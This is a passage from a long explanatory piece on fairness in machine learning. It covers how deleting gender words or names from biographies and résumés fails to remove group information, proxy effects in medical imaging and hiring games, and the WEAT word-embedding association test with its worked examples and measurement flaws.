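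Deleting the gender words narrowed the gender gaps and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged. But some occupations still had large gaps, and the gaps still followed existing imbalances. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and the gap in women's favour fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the word-list classifier, from 0.86 to 0.71 for the averaged embeddings and from 0.82 to 0.74 for the neural network.

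The researchers trained probes to predict gender from the cleaned text. They used 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations, so occupation could not help predict gender. The word-list probe was right 65.5 per cent of the time and the neural network 68.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Both figures are lower bounds on how accurately gender can be predicted from the text.

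The neural network's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, suggest that it used other gendered words in place of the deleted ones. After the deletion, the words most predictive of gender were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation network gave "women" more weight when trained without the deleted words than when trained with them. A longer deletion list would remove these words too, but after plotting every word's correlation with gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible. The attention weights are also weak evidence of harm, because the network gave weight to "women" even for occupations with little or no gap.

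De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested a network trained on biographies without the word "she". On biographies that contained the word, this network put much more attention on "she" than the network trained with it did. They attribute this to the pre-trained word embeddings, which let a network respond to words missing from its own training data. Removing gendered words from a company's own documents doesn't change an embedding that someone else trained on text containing them.

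### Résumés without names, gendered words or hobbies

*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) used 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms. Men and women often apply for different jobs, and a classifier could tell them apart by their skills alone. To prevent this, the researchers paired each man with a woman who had the same degree level and field of study, similar skills and about as many years of experience, which left 348,000 résumés.

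Each classifier's score is its AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be a woman than a randomly chosen man. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The simpler classifier used weighted word counts. The other, BigBird, is a language model for long documents that can also use style and context.

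| Removed from the résumés | Classifier | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and web links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words, such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most predictive features | BigBird | 0.78 |
| Also the 10,000 most predictive features | BigBird | 0.72 |
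| Also the 40,000 most predictive features | BigBird | 0.54 |

Switching the language model to BigBird recovered most of the group information that the deletions had hidden. Among applicants for the same job, BigBird still scored 0.80. An employer that anonymised its résumés years ago and has since upgraded its language model may therefore have partly reversed the anonymisation.

Some of the remaining signal comes from an incomplete deletion list. BigBird's most predictive remaining words included "his", "actress", "mom" and "brother". But removing its 100 most predictive features lowered the AUC only from 0.82 to 0.81, so these overt words explain little of the signal. The rest is spread thinly over thousands of features, as in the voting example.

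The last three rows probably make deletion look more effective than it is, because the researchers removed the features from the test résumés without retraining BigBird. A retrained model could have learned to use what was left. The researchers also measured how the removal affected a separate model that predicted which applicants had received a callback. Its performance began to drop only when the AUC for gender had fallen to about 0.7. A published method for removing gender from word vectors, rather than from the text, lowered a simpler classifier's AUC only from 0.68 to 0.67.

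Parasurama and Sedoc conclude that even a simple screener will learn to tell men from women in anonymised résumés and pass on any bias in its training data. But they did not report whether the callback model scored men and women differently, so *Bias in Bios* provides stronger evidence about decisions.

### Images, where there is nothing to delete

Medical images, unlike text, contain no words that an engineer can find and remove. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. On X-rays the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and the networks also worked on images from outside their training data. The obvious explanations accounted poorly for these results, since body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 and the distribution of disease 0.61. The networks could still predict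 race when the researchers cropped the images or added noise to them, often when clinical experts could not. A hospital could therefore remove every mention of race from its records and still give a diagnostic model images that reveal it, without knowing which pixels carry the information.

The same is true of sex. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict patients' sex from a public collection of chest X-rays and obtained an AUC of 0.998. This is less surprising because male and female chests differ visibly.

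### When proxies do damage

A network that can predict sex almost perfectly from an X-ray does not necessarily diagnose one sex worse than the other. Ceccon and colleagues trained a network to detect chest diseases in the same images, and its true positive rates for men and women differed by only 0.01.

The researchers then corrupted the training data by changing a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. For the X-rays, a "favourable" label is a diagnosis that leads to treatment, so the change marked some sick women as healthy. They did not change the test data, and they kept the protected attribute out of the inputs. The table shows the gap in true positive rate between the two groups for five of their eight cases.

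| Task and protected attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% changed | Gap with all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest disease, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Violent crime in a community, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Income above $50,000, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

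The formula a·x + b·P(g = 1 | x) predicts this pattern. Changing the labels increases b, and the AUC reflects how much the probability varies from person to person. Neither has much effect without the other. Where the other features revealed the group, the model learned to withhold the favourable prediction from that group. Where they revealed little, it could not penalise that group selectively, and in the employment data the true positive rate fell for both groups.

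Removing proxies helped in the same circumstances. The researchers deleted features one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the protected attribute, and the corrupted labels did less damage after each deletion. The improvement was larger in the income data than in the employment data. In another test, with the original labels, deleting a single feature sharply reduced unfairness by marital status in the income data, where the AUC was 0.99, but barely changed unfairness by race in the employment data.

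Ceccon and colleagues added the label bias themselves, so they could control how much there was. An employer cannot look up the amount of bias in its own labels, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. The résumé screener is still vulnerable to proxy discrimination because its labels are recruiters' past invitations, which could easily depend on sex, and the AUC of 0.82 for cleaned résumés is between those of the strong and weak proxies in the table.

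### Hiring games with no demographic inputs

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied a blind hiring system that employers used in practice. The vendor, pymetrics, asks applicants to play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each job, it trains a classifier to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The classifier then recommends applicants who score above 0.5. The researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

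The classifiers' inputs were features of the applicants' play. In an earlier audit of the company's code, reported in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) confirmed that the training data contained no demographic information or overt proxies such as postcodes. The company paid for the audit and some of its employees are co-authors, although the auditors kept control of the methods and results. The company did use demographic data to test each model before release, running it on a separate set of more than 10,000 players whose sex and race it knew. It withheld the model if any group's pass rate was less than four-fifths of the highest group's.

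That threshold comes from the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact if it fell below the threshold and the difference was statistically significant. Across all positions, the classifiers recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic, 53.3 per cent of Asian and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90 per cent of the highest, which is well above the threshold and agrees with the company's published analysis.

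The result changed when the researchers examined each position separately, following US guidelines. After correcting for the number of tests, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions they could test, or 10.6 per cent. These positions received 25.9 per cent of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3 per cent of positions and 14.7 per cent of applications.

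Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study, explains how pooling positions can hide disparities, using the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each type of job. The tool recommends 70 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for finance. It recommends half of each group overall, but in finance it recommends Black applicants at only 0.6 times the rate of white applicants (30/50). In the real data, only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so the pooled figure seems to have hidden the disparities mostly by mixing them with many positions where the groups fared about equally, and less by cancelling them against disparities in the other direction.

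It is less clear why models that had passed a test before release later produced these results. One possible reason is that applicants for a particular job differ from the balanced set of players on whom the company tested the model. The 2020 audit covered only the tests before release, not how models performed on real applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether race could be predicted from the way people play, but the game data must contain some information about it. The classifiers receive nothing else, so two groups can have different recommendation rates for the same position only if their game data differ. We don't know how much information about race the data contain, or why the differences between groups affect the recommendations. The classifiers may have picked up traits that help people do the job, or traits that happened to be common among the 50 employees they learned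 from. The study had no measure of job performance to tell these apart. Its results are good evidence that a model can produce unequal outcomes without being given race, but they don't establish proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense, where a feature is useful because of its link to race.

### What deletion achieves, and why auditors need the attribute

Deletion guarantees that two applicants whose remaining inputs are identical will get the same score, whatever their sex. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from biographies and swapped the other gender words, classifiers that had been trained with those words changed their predictions for 4.6 to 12.2 per cent of people. A classifier that never receives the words cannot change its predictions when they are swapped. The researchers compare deletion to the curtain in a blind orchestra audition, which helps even though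 the jury can still hear the candidates' shoes.

Reducing the influence of the features most correlated with protected attributes is the most common remedy in algorithmic hiring, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. It also fits laws that forbid basing decisions on those attributes, whereas adjusting scores by group may conflict with those laws. Deleting these features is most worthwhile when a few of them carry most of the group information, the labels are suspect and the features add little to legitimate prediction. It achieves least when the group information is spread over thousands of words or pixels.

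Removing the protected attribute can also make a model worse for the group it is supposed to protect. A two-year gap in employment may be less informative about a woman who took parental leave than about a man who did not. A model that cannot distinguish them must give the gap the same weight for both, and if most past applicants were men, that weight will suit men better.

A company can remove the attribute from the model's inputs and still keep it in its records. Without those records, nobody can compare true positive rates, train a probe, find the features most correlated with sex or undo the omitted-variable effect. In the team-sport example, an engineer who has the sex field during training can fit both coefficients, obtain a = 1 and b = 2, and then score new applicants on a·x alone, without giving the finished model their sex. The gap between men and women falls from 1 point to 0.5.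 Tschantz mentions this type of arrangement, whose rationale is that training on a protected attribute may be acceptable even where using it to classify people is not. The correction works only if the equation includes everything else that affects the ratings and is related to both sex and the sport.

Missing records limited the pymetrics study too. Employers decide whether pymetrics may ask applicants for demographic information, and about 60 per cent of applicants had no recorded race, so the researchers were unable to check for adverse impact against Black applicants in more than half of the 1,746 positions.

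## Association between word vectors and the test that measures it

An auditor who has no records of applicants' sex or race can still examine the word vectors a screener uses. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) requires only the vectors and four lists of words, so the auditor can run it before anyone has applied for a job. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced the test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* to find out whether vectors learned from ordinary text contain the associations that psychologists had measured in people.

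### From four word lists to one number

The target lists X and Y contain the words under study, such as "engineer" and "programmer" in X and "nurse" and "teacher" in Y. The attribute lists A and B contain the words they are compared with, in this case male words in A and female words in B. The term "attribute" comes from psychology and does not mean a protected attribute. In many tests, A and B contain pleasant and unpleasant words, and the target lists contain words that represent the protected groups.

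Each target word w gets a score, which is its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

Suppose "engineer" has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "man", 0.26 with "he", 0.18 with "woman" and 0.14 with "she". The average is 0.28 for the male words and 0.16 for the female words, so its score is the difference, 0.12. Averaging over several words reduces the noise from words that have more than one meaning.

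Let the other invented scores be 0.08 for "programmer", −0.06 for "nurse" and −0.10 for "teacher". The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y:

s(X, Y, A, B) = (0.12 + 0.08) − (−0.06 − 0.10) = 0.36

The effect size d is the difference between the two lists' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

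The two means are 0.10 and −0.08, which differ by 0.18. The mean of all four scores is 0.01, and the scores differ from it by 0.11, 0.07, −0.07 and −0.11. The average of the squared differences is 0.0085, and its square root is about 0.092. So d is 0.18/0.092, or about 1.95.

This is close to the maximum of 2. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the same research, gives this maximum in a footnote. The limit exists because the standard deviation is calculated across both lists and so includes the gap between them. Even if all the words within each list had identical scores, every word would lie half the gap away from the overall mean, so the standard deviation is always at least half the gap. Some researchers use the sample standard deviation, which here divides the sum of the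 squared distances by 3 instead of 4 and lowers d to 1.69.

A positive d means that X is more associated with A and Y with B, and a negative d means the reverse (*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, 2024). Researchers commonly call values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) still gives these thresholds, which come from Cohen's d, a similar measure in psychology that has no upper limit.

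The permutation test checks whether the statistic depends on how the target words are grouped. It pools X and Y, splits the pool into two equal lists in every possible way (only six for a pool of four words), and recalculates the statistic for each split.

| Words in the first list | Test statistic |
|---|---|
| engineer, programmer | 0.36 |
| engineer, nurse | 0.08 |
| engineer, teacher | 0.00 |
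| programmer, nurse | 0.00 |
| programmer, teacher | −0.08 |
| nurse, teacher | −0.36 |

The real grouping has the highest value, which is the strongest result four words can produce. The published formula defines the p-value as the share of splits that exceed the observed statistic, which here is zero. Statisticians usually count the observed split too, which makes p 1/6, or about 0.17, well above the customary threshold of 0.05. Lists too short to rule out chance can therefore still produce a d close to its maximum. With three words in each list there are 20 splits, so the smallest possible p is 0.05. With eight words in each list there are 12,870 splits.

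### The test for people that WEAT imitates

WEAT is modelled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the IAT with a thought experiment in which a person has to say "hello" to male faces and male names and "goodbye" to female faces and female names, as fast as possible. This is easy. If the rule for names is reversed, so that "hello" goes with male faces and female names, most people will slow down or make mistakes. The difference in speed indicates how strongly they associate the names with the faces.

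In the race version, participants press one key for Black first names and another for white first names. They then use the same keys to sort pleasant and unpleasant words. Next they alternate between the two tasks, with Black names and pleasant words sharing a key. They practise sorting the names with the keys swapped, then repeat the combined task with white names and pleasant words sharing a key. A participant who is faster in the second combined round than in the first associates pleasant words more strongly with white names than with Black names.

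WEAT keeps the IAT's word lists and replaces response time with cosine similarity. Its "subjects" are words, so its d describes variation among words rather than among people, as the IAT's does. Caliskan and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two numbers directly. They liken a WEAT result to an average over everyone who wrote the text, which hides how the writers differ, and note that people who write on the web do not represent any one population.

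Psychologists disagree about how well the IAT predicts behaviour. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a review that Greenwald co-wrote, combined 122 research reports and found an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgments and physiological responses. For tests about Black and white people, the average was 0.236, twice the correlation for self-reported attitudes. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, put the correlation for these tests at 0.148 and concluded that the IAT offers "little insight into who will discriminate against whom". Correlations of 0.236 and 0.148 correspond to about 6 and 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

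In *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) replied that the critics had included many correlations that no theory predicted, such as those between a race IAT and behaviour towards white people. They also argued that a small correlation can matter a lot to society if the bias affects many people, or the same people repeatedly. That argument doesn't justify using the IAT to identify individuals who will discriminate. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* advises against using it to label people, partly because the same person can score differently on different occasions.

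Later research has not raised the average correlation between IAT scores and behavior. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, pooled 217 reports and found an average correlation of about 0.10 for the standard IAT. Results varied so much that they expected correlations from −0.14 to 0.32, and the median study had only 40 participants. The few studies with the most suitable methods averaged 0.37. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* found an average of 0.079 across 250 outcomes.

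It is also unclear whether the IAT measures anything people could not report themselves. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, finds no evidence that it does. But *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* reports that IATs about race and hair predicted white Americans' support for a Black woman suing over discrimination against her natural hairstyle, after accounting for their stated attitudes.

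This dispute affects WEAT because people have used the IAT's record to explain why WEAT matters. The editorial summary that *Science* published with Caliskan and colleagues' paper gave the IAT's "predictive value" as the reason to care about the result. But even if the IAT predicted human behaviour perfectly, researchers would still have to test models to find out whether a model's word vectors predict its decisions.

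### Ten tests on text from the web

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors that GloVe's creators had already trained on the Common Crawl web archive. The text contained 840 billion words and symbols, and each of the 2.2 million distinct ones had a vector of 300 numbers. Using ready-made vectors left the researchers fewer choices that could influence the result and let them test something companies might use. They also took their word lists from earlier psychological studies.

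They repeated eight IATs and added two tests using names from a hiring experiment. The table gives d for people, for the GloVe vectors and for word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. A positive d means that the first target list has the stronger relative association with the first attribute list.

| Target lists (X, Y) | Attribute lists (A, B) | d, people | d, GloVe | d, word2vec |
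|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same groups, names from the hiring experiment | Pleasant, unpleasant | – | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| Names from the hiring experiment | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | – | 1.28 | 0.72 |
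| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male terms, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science, arts | Male terms, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental disease, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The flower and insect test checks the method, since nearly everyone finds flowers more pleasant than insects and nobody considers this a social problem. The vectors reproduced that association purely from the words that appear around the names of flowers and insects.

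All ten GloVe results were statistically significant and in the expected direction. The word2vec vectors reproduced nine of them but showed no association between age and pleasantness. Caliskan and colleagues attribute the weaker replication to the smaller body of text, in which many of the names are rare. They describe the other nine effects as large, though two of the three results for race (0.58 and 0.72) are medium by the usual convention. The gender results barely changed between the two sets of vectors, so they are the strongest evidence in the table that the associations don't depend on one training method or one collection of text.

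What "pleasant" means also affects how to interpret the race results. The longer list of pleasant words includes "diploma" and "vacation", and the unpleasant list includes "jail" and "poverty". A group's names could end up closer to "poverty" because writers express hostility towards the group, or because they report that many of its members are poor. WEAT's single score doesn't distinguish between these explanations. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) makes the related objection that WEAT mixes the attitudes writers openly express with those they hold implicitly, whereas psychologists designed the IAT to isolate the implicit ones.

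### First names are already proxies

The vectors in these tests represent words, not individual people, and the tests for race use first names instead of anyone's recorded race. "Emily" and "Greg" stand for one group, for example, and "Lakisha" and "Jamal" for the other. The names can do this because people associate them with racial groups, both when reading and in what they write, so they have proxy capacity in the sense used for the résumé screener. An attribute-blind screener that receives an applicant's name also receives a vector containing the associations that name had in the training text.

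In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported a hiring experiment in which they sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to about 1,300 job advertisements, varying only the names. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview offer. Caliskan and colleagues tested the same names, except for a few that were too rare, and obtained the effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 in the table.

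The researchers regard this as further evidence that implicit bias helps explain the employers' behaviour. The 2016 draft went further and treated closeness to pleasant words as a proxy for an interview invitation. But the employers did not consult word vectors, and the researchers compared whole lists, not individual names. A more demanding test would check whether the names closest to unpleasant words also received the fewest invitations.

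Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give an example of how the association could enter a system's output. Suppose a program rates film reviews by scoring each word for its closeness to positive and negative words and adding up the scores. Replacing a European American actor's name with an African American one would tend to lower a review's rating, even though the actor's race was not an input to the program.

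Using names also limits what the test can cover. The original IAT had 50 names for each racial group, but 18 of the African American names were too rare in the web text to include. The researchers then dropped 18 European American names at random to keep the lists equal. The results therefore leave out applicants whose names rarely appear online.

### Comparing vectors with census and labour statistics

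An association in text can also be an accurate record of the world. To examine this, Caliskan and colleagues devised a companion test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It has one list of target words, each with a known real-world quantity, such as the percentage of women in an occupation. Each word's score is

s(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together

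Each word's score has the same numerator as in WEAT, but it is divided by the spread of that word's own cosines. The researchers then fit a straight line to see how well the scores predict the real-world quantity.

Princeton CITP's blog post compared the female association of 50 occupation words with the percentage of women in each job, according to 2015 US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90, so the association scores accounted for about 81 per cent of the variation in the percentage of women across these occupations. The researchers simplified some job titles because each vector represents a single word, so "chemical engineer", for example, became "engineer".

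They also tested 50 first names that Americans give to both boys and girls, such as "Kelly", "Taylor" and "Jordan". The correlation between a name's female association and the percentage of people with that name who are women was 0.84. They suggest the correlation was lower than for occupations because the name statistics were from the 1990 census. Even a name given to both sexes can therefore provide the résumé screener with a fairly good estimate of the probability that an applicant is a woman.

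An accurate association can still be harmful to use. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out that a historian could use the gender associations of occupations to infer who did which jobs from old advertisements, but an employer who used them to judge applicants would be treating people unfairly. The blog post therefore uses "bias" in a morally neutral sense that covers facts, prejudices and harmless preferences. WEAT cannot separate these because it uses no information about the world outside the text, and WEFAT can check an association only if somebody has collected statistics on it.

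The researchers also looked at machine translation, where an association can change the output. At the time, Google Translate turned two Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". According to the draft, the gender association of the 50 occupation words almost perfectly predicted which pronoun the translator would use. This is more direct evidence about a working system than the hiring comparison, but it doesn't show that the translator used those vectors, because the translator and the vectors could both reflect the same pattern in similar text.

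### Tracing a score to newspaper articles

Brunet and colleagues' method estimates how GloVe vectors would shift if a document were missing from the training data. They measured bias with WEAT's d and defined a document's contribution as d for vectors trained on all the documents minus d for vectors trained without that one. They applied this to the science and arts test and to the instruments and weapons test.

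In the *New York Times* articles, d averaged 1.14 for science and arts. Retraining the vectors on identical text changed d by about 0.12 (one standard deviation), because training starts from random numbers. This variation is large enough to hide the effect of a typical article, so the estimates were checked by removing sets of articles and retraining several times. The r² between the estimated and actual changes in d was at least 0.985 in every setting.

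Most articles had almost no effect on the association between men and science. Among the 50 most influential, those that strengthened it were mainly reports on male engineers and scientists, including obituaries and a list of new members of an academy of sciences. Those that weakened it included interviews with female scientists and an article about unequal pay and recognition in astronomy. Some influential articles contained none of the listed science or arts words, only synonyms. They affected the association through shared neighbours, which also make "nurse" closer to female words than direct counts imply.

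Removing 0.07 per cent of the articles was enough to reverse the sign of d. The same selection method also worked on word2vec vectors, whose d fell from 1.35 to 0.11 when the researchers removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the GloVe score, less than 1 per cent of the total.

The score is this sensitive partly because the vectors of rare words depend on few documents. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and changing the vectors of a few such words can move the average for a whole list. Brunet and colleagues warn that somebody could use this to manipulate the score. For example, a company could delete a small set of articles and report a d near zero, while words outside the four lists might still carry much of the same gender information.

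### One score, two possible screeners

A high and statistically significant d shows that, in these particular vectors trained on this particular text, the words in X are on average closer to A relative to B than the words in Y are, and that few random regroupings of the same words would produce so large a difference. The text must contain some pattern that produces this association, although Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training can strengthen it.

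The test measures the difference between X and Y, so it does not show whether either list is closer to the male or the female words. If all four scores in the worked example were 0.2 higher, "nurse" would score 0.14 and "teacher" 0.10, so both would be closer to the male words than to the female ones. But d would still be 1.95, because the gap and the standard deviation would not change.

*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* notes that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype is present, but a low score cannot prove that it is absent. For instance, in Brunet and colleagues' vectors from Simple English Wikipedia, musical instruments were not significantly more associated with pleasant words than weapons were, probably because the encyclopedia is small and plainly written.

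If all vectors have length 1, cosine similarity equals the dot product, so a word's WEAT score is its dot product with a single vector, the average of the vectors in A minus the average of those in B. Suppose A contains career words, B contains family words, and this difference vector is (0.5, 0). If "John" is (0.6, 0.8) and "Amy" is (−0.6, 0.8), John's score is 0.3 and Amy's is −0.3. How the vectors affect decisions depends on the weights of the model that uses them.

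A screener that multiplies a name's two numbers by the weights 0 and 1 gives both applicants 0.8 points for their names. A screener with the weights 1 and 0 gives John 0.6 points and Amy −0.6. The WEAT result is the same for both screeners because its formula doesn't use their weights. To find out whether a company's screener is more like the first or the second, an auditor has to inspect its weights or change the names on some résumés and compare the scores.

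## Faults in the association test as a measuring instrument

WEAT can also mislead an auditor about the vectors themselves, regardless of how a screener uses them. An instrument is valid if its readings reflect what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if they stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. WEAT is less valid because of its formula and less reliable because it depends on short word lists.

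### Vector length and word frequency

Suppose a text associates "engineer" equally with "he" and "she", so that the vector for "engineer" has a dot product of 1 with each of their vectors. Suppose also that the vectors for "engineer" and "he" have length 2 and the vector for "she" has length 2.5. The cosine divides the dot product by both lengths, so "engineer" has a cosine of 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25 with "he" and 1/(2 × 2.5) = 0.20 with "she". WEAT subtracts the second cosine from the first and gives "engineer" a male association of 0.05, which comes entirely from the length of the vector for "she".

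Ethayarajh and colleagues derived this fault from skip-gram theory. If the vectors reproduced the corpus statistics perfectly, a word with the same PMI with "he" and "she" would have equal dot products with them. But the squared length of a vector rises with the logarithm of the word's frequency, so the cosines would be equal only if "he" and "she" were equally common. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, cite the same theoretical work for the opposite relationship, in which frequent words have shorter vectors. Unequal lengths cause the fault either way, but the direction of the error would change.

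WEAT subtracts the scores of one target list from those of the other, which cancels the error only if the words in both lists are equally close to gendered words in general. Suppose X contains jobs and Y contains tools, and words for people appear more often near the jobs. Every job has a dot product of 2 with both "he" and "she", and every tool has a dot product of 1 with both. All the target vectors have length 2, while "he" has length 2 and "she" has length 2.5. Each job then scores 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 and each tool 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. The effect size d is 2, its maximum, even though every word has the same dot product with "he" as with "she".

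Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the problem often goes unnoticed in gender tests, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent in most texts. Pleasant and unpleasant words don't form natural pairs like these, so tests for race are more vulnerable to the problem.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022) reply in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* that nobody knows how much the information in vector length affects fairness, and that some systems use the cosine directly, for example to group similar documents. Their reply seems right for those systems. If a résumé screener ranked applicants by the cosine between résumé and job advertisement, a difference in cosine caused by vector length would affect the ranking as much as any other. But the length effect is an error when researchers use WEAT to describe what a text associates with women and men.

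### A score without a scale

An auditor who sees only d and the p-value cannot distinguish strong associations from ones a hundred times weaker, because dividing every association score by 100 changes neither. In the earlier worked example, "engineer" scored 0.12, "programmer" 0.08, "nurse" −0.06 and "teacher" −0.10. After the division, the gap between the lists' means falls from 0.18 to 0.0018, but the standard deviation also falls by a factor of 100, so d is still 1.95. The p-value stays the same because the test statistic shrinks by the same factor for every regrouping of the words.

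A stereotype can grow stronger while d falls. If the score for "engineer" rises from 0.12 to 0.50 and the others stay the same, the gap between the means doubles to 0.37. But the scores in X are further apart, which raises the standard deviation to 0.238, and d drops to 1.56. Schröder and colleagues prove that d reaches its extremes only when all the words within each list have the same score. A poor grouping can also make d zero. Putting "engineer" and "teacher" in one list and "programmer" and "nurse" in the other gives exactly zero, although each of the four words leans towards one gender.

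When each target list contains only one word, the standard deviation is half the gap between the two words' scores, so the effect size d is always 2 or −2 unless the scores are identical. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to get opposite results when comparing "door" (X) with "curtain" (Y).

| Attribute words (A, B) | Test statistic | d | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | "Door" is more male |
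| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | "Door" is more female |

They did the same with "dog" and "cat". The test statistic was 0.063 with "masculine" and "feminine" and only 0.001 with "womanly" and "manly", but the effect size d was 2 both times, and the verdicts were again opposite.

The example is somewhat weaker evidence against the test than it looks. Ethayarajh and colleagues call these results highly significant, but two words allow only two groupings, so the published formula can give only a p-value of 0 or 0.5. Counting the observed grouping as well raises the zeros to 0.5. The "inconclusive" verdict depends on the order of the attribute words. With "boyish" first, d would be 2 and the verdict "more male", so two of the three pairs agree about "door". The standard tests have at least eight words in most of their lists, which stops d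 from being automatically extreme, but the choice of attribute words can still change the answer.

### Different words for the same group

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier research, and some gave no reason for their choices. Some lists already contained the association they were supposed to detect. A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", which would make domestic work appear closer to women in embeddings trained on almost any text. A list of Black surnames and a list of white surnames both contained "Harris" and "Robinson".

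Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar studying whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained skip-gram vectors on reviews of romance novels and, separately, on reviews of history and biography. They measured how close six published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words. Results were similar across the six lists for romance but varied widely for history and biography. The genres looked the same with some lists and considerably different with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which earlier paper the list came from.

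Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested how much the result depends on the choice of word pair. They used each of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", to label 320 professions as male or female in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. For WEAT's word score with one word in each attribute list, agreement between the pairs was 0.45 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only about a quarter of the professions got the same label from all ten pairs. Small changes to the target word could also change the label. With "she" and "he", "surgeon" was labelled male and "surgeons" female.

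The disagreement arises because the pairs define different directions. Each direction runs from one word's vector to the other's, and a profession's label depends on which way it leans along that direction. The average cosine between two of the ten directions was 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. That is very close for word vectors, since directions between random words average a cosine of 0, but a profession can still easily lean one way on one direction and the other way on another.

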